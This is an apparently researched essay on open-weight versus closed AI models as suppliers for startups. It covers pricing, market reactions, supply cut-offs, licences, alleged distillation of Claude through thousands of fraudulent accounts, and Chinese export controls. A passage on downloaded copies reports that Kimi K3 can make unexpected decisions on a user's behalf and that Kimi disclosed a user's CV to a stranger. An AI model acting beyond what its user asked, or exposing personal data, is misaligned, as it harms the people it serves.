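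The two-tier forecast depends on how fast training costs change. Matsuoka estimates that a frontier training run costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and that the computing used grows 2.5-fold a year. The run would cost $18 billion in 2030 if the price of computing falls 25% a year, or $38 billion if it falls only 10% a year. Matching the previous generation by post-training an open-weight model costs $40 million in 2026, falling 40% a year to about $5 million in 2030. Frontier providers would then have to recover their costs from the minority of customers who need the best model, while open-weight models did the routine work at prices close to the cost of running them.

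Matsuoka's starting figure looks too high. Jared Kaplan's upper limit on training computation for most of Anthropic's 2026 models would cost only about $160 million at DeepSeek V3's cost per operation. At the same growth rates, that cost would reach $2 billion to $4 billion in 2030, or 400 to 800 times the cost of the cheap route, compared with Matsuoka's 3,600 to 7,400 times. The tiers would still exist, but a frontier provider could pay for its training with far fewer premium customers.

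Matsuoka also asks whether the data centres now under construction can earn back their cost. Planned capacity grows 2.6-fold by 2029, while better software cuts the data read from memory per token by 30% a year. If token use doubles every year, demand for memory reads grows 2.7-fold in three years and roughly fills the planned capacity. If token use grows by half each year, demand rises only 16% over the same period and more than half the capacity is idle. The five scenarios follow largely from this calculation.

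| Scenario | Matsuoka's probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating Landlord Oligopoly | 25% | Owners of older chips set the price of ordinary tokens |
| Commoditization Crash | 25% | Demand grows too slowly, and owners of the most expensive chips take heavy losses |
| Jevons Absorption | 20% | Use grows at least 2.5-fold a year and fills the new capacity |
| System-Layer Re-differentiation | 18% | Premium prices hold, and profit moves to the software and data around models |
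| Geopolitical Bifurcation | 12% | Export controls extend to model weights and split the market |

These probabilities are personal judgements. The probability of the crash scenario rose from 15% to 30% and then fell to 25% over five revisions. Matsuoka discloses preparing the analysis with Anthropic's Claude and adopting review comments from OpenAI's ChatGPT, since the analysis covers the prospects of both companies. The inputs are more useful than the probabilities because anyone can check the inputs as new figures come out.

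### How closed providers have priced the tiers

Matsuoka's forecast depends on premium prices holding up while ordinary ones collapse. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a model in which customers with low-value work take the open option and those with high-value work stay with the premium provider. In this model, the provider cuts prices for customers in between to keep them.

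At first, OpenAI cut prices most at the cheap end. In July it cut Luna's price by 80%, and according to Axios it cut Terra's by 20% and left Sol's unchanged. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that engineering work reduced serving costs by 20% and raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. Even if those savings are separate, together they lower costs by only about 30%, so Luna's price probably fell partly because OpenAI accepted a lower margin or had been charging far above cost.

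Prices for mid-tier models soon fell too. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its best model, Fable 5. By early September, OpenAI had cut Sol's output price by a third and was selling the new GPT-6 Astra above it. Sol's November successor cost half as much again.

Among the cheapest models, Willison lists Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-6 Luna and a tenth of the price of Haiku 4.5. Among premium models, Fable 5.2 costs as much for input as Fable 5 did and 20% less for output. Google planned to double the prices of two of its larger Gemini 4 models on 1 December. Matsuoka treats a cut of more than 30% in flagship prices as the sign that cheap models are pulling down premium prices. Sol's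 price fell by more than that, but only as OpenAI moved its premium price to a newer model. So far, premium prices have held and mid-tier prices have come under pressure, much as the Toulouse model predicts.

### Share prices after R1 and Kimi K3

The market took a week to react to R1. By 27 January 2025, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of the US App Store, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), and Nvidia had lost about $590 billion in market value. Investors reacted to K3 almost at once. Taboga compares closing prices on 24 and 27 January 2025 with those on 15 and 17 July 2026.

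| Share or index | After R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chipmakers | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no figure | −35.1% |

Taboga's interpretation is that investors learned different things from the two releases. R1's very low reported training cost made them doubt that the industry would need as many chips as they had assumed. K3 was priced close to the best closed models, and investors learned little from it about the cost of computing. It showed that another company could supply a model of that quality, which hurt the labs most similar to Moonshot. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 came out. Alibaba and Tencent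 also develop open-weight models, but they have cloud services, other products and large customer bases, and their shares barely moved.

Sales data make this plausible. Zhang and colleagues found in their study of OpenRouter that a new frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies account for about four fifths of that loss, and price cuts for almost none of it. A rival's release is therefore a direct threat to a company that mainly sells models. But the market was growing so fast that the typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned about as much as before, so a model can lose share without losing revenue. Use of Zhipu's models kept growing through August.

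Taboga doesn't claim that either release caused the falls. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July investors were also revaluing chip stocks while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. He doesn't try to separate these influences. Good news elsewhere could also have offset part of the releases' effect, so that effect could have been larger than the falls.

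The comparison also lacks January 2025 figures for Zhipu and MiniMax, so it can't show whether R1 would have hurt them as much as K3 did. It covers one trading day after R1 but two after K3. Even so, the difference for Nvidia is hard to dismiss. The stock fell 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100 after R1 and only 1.5 points more after K3.

R1 was also unusual among model releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares more exposed to AI usually did better than others around 29 releases by American companies and DeepSeek. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) found that the extra return on AI-exposed shares was linked to long prompts and experienced users but not to the use of open-weight models. Investors seem to have expected open-weight use itself to bring listed companies little profit.

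Moonshot's experience after the release fits Taboga's wider argument. The weights attracted customers, but Moonshot needed scarce computing power to earn money from them, and within days it had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the machines to serve them. Anthropic soon released Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the main index of model quality. Moonshot still gained from K3, and was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

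Data may be the hardest layer to protect. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude as training data. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data in K3. If distillation works well, conversations with customers give a frontier provider less protection than it hopes. Taboga considers the question open, partly because copying works poorly on long tasks.

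### The precedent of open-source software

Software companies faced a similar threat in the 1990s, when programmers began giving away operating systems and web servers that competed with commercial products. Taboga argues that closed software survived because most customers wanted a complete system with support. Organisations with their own engineers used the free versions because they could inspect and change them. Free web servers also helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for databases and, later, cloud computing.

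Some of the threatened companies came to profit from the free software. Microsoft now sells Linux on its cloud, and Oracle bought the company that developed MySQL, a free rival to its own database. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have similarly published open-weight models. Nvidia has a particularly good reason to do so, since anyone who runs a free model needs chips.

Taboga acknowledges two limits to the comparison. Companies whose main product became free could lose heavily, even where the industry as a whole did well. And companies, rather than volunteers, pay to train open-weight models and publish them for commercial reasons that can change. Meta released its Llama models openly through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. It published the small Muse Glimmer in August but now keeps its strongest models to itself. One reason for such a change, according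 to the theory of Xu and colleagues, is that a developer may restrict openness once keeping its customers becomes more valuable than winning new ones.

Free software and free models also differ in running costs. A company can install free software on a thousand machines for little more than the cost of the machines, but every token a free model generates uses computing power.

Free software can also keep improving without its original author, because anyone can fix a bug or add a feature. Improving a model usually takes much more money. Cursor improved Kimi K2.5, but the computing it added cost several times as much as the base model's training. Most startups would have to wait for another developer to release a better one.

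If the releases stopped, the effect on startups would depend on the work they do. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model loses half its share within nine weeks in programming, so a coding startup using last year's weights would soon fall behind its competitors. In role-play, a model takes seven months to lose half its share. They found no decline in translation, so a translation startup could probably keep an old model for years.

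## Licences, contracts, laws and interruptions of supply

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models for every customer, hours after the US government ordered it to stop foreigners using them. Four months later, China proposed rules that would require its companies to get permission before sending some models abroad. A startup can therefore lose a supplier of closed or open-weight models for reasons unrelated to price or quality. Suppliers also cut off individual customers, raise prices, withdraw models and compete with the companies they supply. Open weights help with most of these problems, but how much they help depends on whether somebody will run the model at a price the startup can pay.

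### Windsurf and the terms of closed providers

Windsurf is a code editor with AI agents. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic ended nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to three Claude models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf had been willing to keep paying, according to its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025), written before Cognition bought the company.

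Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, and Kaplan thought it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power.

Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other sellers, but not enough for all its users. It removed Claude from its free and trial plans, though users on those plans could still connect their own Anthropic accounts, and it offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Even a closed model can have several sellers, and a rival closed model can partly replace it.

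OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Cognition bought Windsurf instead. By 16 July, about six weeks after the cut, all paying Windsurf users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. The timing supports Kaplan's explanation about OpenAI, although Anthropic was also adding capacity. Open weights would help Windsurf more now than they would have then because, according to OpenRouter, only a few labs' models worked well as agents before 2026.

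A supplier's general rules on ownership can also cut off a startup. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A startup in Singapore that sold itself to a Chinese company would therefore lose access to Claude.

The commercial terms of Anthropic and OpenAI also forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. This makes it harder to leave either provider, because a startup that has used Claude for a year has thousands of good answers in its logs, which would be the cheapest examples for training a small model to take over the work. A company training a model to sort its own invoices is probably not competing with Anthropic, but one selling a coding agent might be. To be safe, the startup can reuse its customers' requests and pay for new answers from a model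 whose owner allows distillation, as DeepSeek does.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anyone could buy Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went mostly to vetted organisations (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. Earlier that year, Anthropic had also limited the first Mythos model to a chosen group, so a startup outside that group could not buy the most capable model.

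Three days after the June release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny access to both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. Its other models remained available.

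The administration feared that hostile users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders rely mainly on Anthropic's account of the evidence.

In late June, the government let Anthropic reopen Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and Fable 5 came back worldwide.

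The interruption probably did most startups little harm, because few could have come to rely on a three-day-old model. A similar order against a model that products had used for a year would be far more damaging. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to control every tool or agent that passes requests to a restricted model, since a foreign employee could be using the model through that tool. A startup with one foreign engineer might have to trace where all its internal tools send their text.

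New frontier models may also arrive later than customers expect. Martin reports that President Trump signed an order in June requiring federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

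Governments can't withdraw published weights in this way because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, people can copy and pass them on indefinitely. A government could still forbid hosts in its country to sell access to a model, and a startup that couldn't run the model itself would then lose access.

### What a downloaded copy secures

A startup that pays a host for access to an open-weight model usually has no copy of its own, but storing one is cheap. Kimi K3's download is 1.56 terabytes, which would cost about $31 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. With a copy, the startup can keep using the exact model it built its product around, whatever the developer does.

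Running the copy can cost far more. A machine for Qwen3.8-27B rents for about $530 a month, so a startup that depends on that model could fairly easily run it without a host. A machine for V4-Pro rents for about $26,900 a month, so a startup that spends $2,000 a month on V4-Pro tokens needs some host to keep selling them. Hosts have little reason to keep an old model running once most customers have left, so the startup could lose access even though its right to use the model is permanent.

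Even a model's developer can run short of hardware. Taboga reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions days after launching K3. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so nobody else could sell the model. Once other hosts had the weights, they could serve the customers Moonshot had turned away. A startup should therefore treat a model with promised weights as closed until the weights are published.

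All hosts also draw on the same supply of accelerators, most of them made by Nvidia. When on-demand H100 rentals sold out in early 2026, a startup with its own copy of a model might still have been unable to find a machine to run it on.

A downloaded model keeps its faults unless someone trains them away. Moonshot has acknowledged that K3 can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, and every host's copy starts with that tendency. Taboga also mentions a 2026 case in which Kimi disclosed a user's CV to an unrelated person. If the cause was how Moonshot's own service handled user data, rather than the model, customers of other hosts were not at risk.

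The same distinction applies to Chinese security law, which Taboga notes obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are. That gives a hospital good reason not to send patient records to Moonshot, but it can use K3 through an independent American host without the records reaching Moonshot.

Open weights also come without a company that will take responsibility for them. Taboga argues that banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier that documents how it handles data, submits to audits and pays if a customer faces a legal claim. A host can sell some of these guarantees, but it may not want to take responsibility for how another company trained the model.

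### The licences compared

DeepSeek released R1, V4 and V4.1-Flash under the MIT License, whose only condition is that users pass on the copyright and licence notice. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache License 2.0, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The Apache License gives similar freedom to the MIT License but also covers patents. Contributors let users use any of their own patents that the contribution needs, and a user who sues over patents in the work loses this patent permission. The Apache License also describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT License doesn't mention patents or say that its permission is permanent, but it has no clause for ending that permission.

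| Model | Licence | Who may sell access | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4 and V4.1-Flash | MIT | Anyone | Pass on the notice |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Anyone | Pass on the licence and notices, and mark changed files |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | Anyone | Pass on the licence and notices, and mark changed files |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Anyone below the revenue limit | Sellers in groups with over $20 million in any twelve months need an agreement with Moonshot |

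In *China is rewriting the rules of open-source software*, Tong (2026) warns that Chinese licences carry conditions that Western users may not expect. That is true of K3, but DeepSeek's models use the MIT licence, which comes from an American university and is among the most permissive in use.

K3's condition would affect most startups through the companies that host the model for them. If Moonshot and a large cloud company failed to agree on terms, the cloud company's customers would have to get K3 somewhere else. The condition does not describe startups that use K3 inside their own products, but it might apply to one whose product amounts to reselling the model. Such a startup should ask a lawyer before its revenue approaches the limit.

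Licences can also differ within a family. Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under the Apache License but limited the 3-billion-parameter version to research. Two of the six small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are based on Meta's Llama, so Meta's licence also applies to them.

Developers can't easily enforce these terms against everyone. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited. A startup has more reason to comply, because it is easier to sue and because investors or buyers are likely to check its licences before investing in it or buying it.

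### Whether three Chinese labs copied Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Because Anthropic does not sell to China, the labs allegedly got the outputs through resellers that spread requests over many fraudulent accounts, with one reseller's network running more than 20,000 at once.

| Lab | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | How Anthropic linked them to the lab |
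|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive topics | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, images | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Request data, infrastructure and the timing of product releases |

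MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions and that, in some cases, other companies saw the same activity on their platforms. But the evidence is mostly in Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders can't inspect. Taboga, writing in October, describes the claims as contested and not yet tested in court.

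It is also unclear how much the labs gained. Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges isn't enough to judge this claim, because even a small set of training examples can have a large effect. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on a thousand examples, and DeepSeek trained its distilled models on 800,000. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would be a trivial amount of pre-training text but could be useful for post-training.

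Labs' results give some reason to doubt that copying Claude was decisive. Until K3 came out, the highest-scoring open-weight model was from Zhipu, which Anthropic did not accuse, rather than MiniMax, which allegedly collected the most from Claude. This is weak evidence, since Zhipu may have learned from other models or copied Claude undetected. Another reason for doubt is that copying works poorly on long tasks.

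The third dispute is about what counts as wrongdoing. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long debate over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that labs routinely use on their own models. It objects that rivals used false accounts and broke its terms. Fake accounts are hard to defend, but the question of who may use a model's outputs for training also affects academic projects such as s1, which was trained on outputs from Google's Gemini.

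If a court found that a developer had trained a model unlawfully, the MIT and Apache licences would give startups using it no compensation from the developer, since both disclaim warranties and liability. Anthropic has already tightened its checks on startup programmes, which it lists among the routes that fraudsters use most, and it looks for requests that try to draw out Claude's reasoning. An honest startup that sends thousands of similar requests to build a test set could attract attention.

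### Whether the next model will be open

Developers can stop publishing weights whenever they like, as Meta has with its strongest models. *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* (Dotan, 2026) says the other American companies that have avoided open release did so because of doubts about the business model and worries about security.

The Chinese government may restrict foreign access to the country's best models. Officials had been discussing limits since June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. In July, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI and also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these aims.

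On 16 October, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's export-control list. The draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that China's draft export controls would restrict models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten most capable. Stan's source for these thresholds is a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The draft would also restrict models of any size trained on data that the state classes as important, and ban exports of those trained on its most sensitive "core data".

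V4-Pro falls under both numerical limits, with 1.6 trillion parameters and probably about a tenth of the threshold number of operations. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter limit. The top-ten test could apply to a small model as easily as a large one, and whether it applies to a given model could change from month to month.

China's draft export controls would exempt access through APIs, websites and apps, even to a restricted model, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would also exempt technology that is already public, so they would not apply to weights people have already downloaded. Developers releasing new open-source technology would get simplified licensing, which *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes as automatic.

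A startup that buys tokens directly from DeepSeek would therefore notice no change. But many American startups avoid doing so and buy Chinese models from American hosts, which need the weights and so would be affected by the draft's new controls.

Approvals have come quickly so far. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and won approval for open releases and overseas licensing, according to the same state-linked account, quoted in AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. On 4 November, while the draft was still open for comment, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has as many parameters as K3.

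Public comment closed on 15 November. Until final rules are in place, companies must register before exporting a listed technology. The Straits Times opinion article *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is not restricting the flow of models but is making clear that it could. The quick approvals fit that view, but they cover only the first weeks and two of the best-known companies. Gradient Flow's advice from the summer, to stop assuming that every future Chinese model will be open, still seems sensible.

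### Restrictions on using Chinese models

Some governments restrict their own use of Chinese AI. Taboga reports that Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and that the Czech government similarly restricted their use in its state administration that July.

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Senate in June 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI developed by entities from countries that the US treats as adversaries, with some exceptions. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, and it will lapse if it is not law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

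None of these measures would ban a private company from using a Chinese model, but they matter to a startup that sells to governments, and they differ in what they cover. The Australian direction covers DeepSeek's products, applications and web services. The American bill would apply based on who developed the AI, so running a Chinese model on American servers might not satisfy it. It is less clear how the bill would apply to a model like Cursor's Composer 2, which an American company made by extensively training Kimi K2.5 further.

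In July 2026, Nvidia and many other American technology companies, including most of the country's AI labs, signed an open letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Taboga, it warned that blanket bans would deny Western companies low-cost models, reduce competition and slow the spread of AI. As a chipmaker, Nvidia has an obvious interest in opposing bans, but a ban would also hurt startups. In Menlo's survey, Chinese models took 89% of American companies' spending on open-weight models, so a ban would remove most of what those companies now choose.

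Taboga favours rules that distinguish a remote Chinese service from weights run on a trusted local machine, with independent tests for risks in the weights themselves. Such rules would fit the evidence on data and behaviour better than one based only on the developer's location.

### Which dependences change

The table compares the two kinds of model for a startup that buys tokens and has no servers of its own.

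| Event | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier cuts off one customer | Find another authorised seller or change model | Buy the same model from another host |
| The developer raises its price | Pay or change model | Move to a cheaper host, if there is one |
| The developer withdraws the model | Change model by the deadline | Keep it for as long as some host sells it |
| The developer launches a competing product | It can also end the startup's access | It can't end access through other hosts |
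| A government forbids sales | Access can end the same day | Published weights remain, but new versions may not come |

Open weights reduce a startup's dependence on any one seller more than its other dependences. A startup using V4.1-Flash can change hosts much more easily than one using Claude can leave Anthropic, because it keeps the same model and most of its prompts and tests. It should still test the new host's copy of the model.

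Companies that build on open-weight models still depend on accelerators and on whoever trains the next model. If Chinese releases stop, they can turn to American developers. OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon and the startup Poolside have all published weights, and Dotan reports that Poolside has refocused entirely on open models. Its co-founder, Eiso Kant, objects to a world in which every company builds on AI from three American firms or from China. Switching to an American model would mean redoing tests and prompts, as with any change of model, and perhaps accepting a weaker one, since Amazon's Ergo trails the closed frontier by more than Kimi K3.1 Pro does.

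A startup that adopts a Chinese open-weight model also takes on risks it did not have with OpenAI. Its next upgrade may need Beijing's approval, and a government customer may reject the model because of its origin. Competitors can download the same model, so the model alone gives the startup no advantage.

A startup can limit the damage from any of these events by keeping a second model tested and ready. Suppose this takes one week of an engineer's time each quarter, which costs about $18,500 a year if the engineer earns $240,000. Suppose also that a sudden cut-off would cost an unprepared startup $150,000 in lost sales and rushed work. The preparation then pays for itself if the chance of a cut-off is above about 12% a year. The risk is probably lower than that for a company selling invoice software, but higher for one that competes with its supplier, as Windsurf did. The same tests also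 show when a cheaper model has become good enough, and that alone may justify the work.

For an American startup worried about a dispute with its provider, a closed model from another company is often an adequate backup. A startup in Berlin or Nairobi has a stronger reason to choose an open-weight backup, because an American order against foreign users could cover several closed providers at once, in which case switching to another American service would not help.
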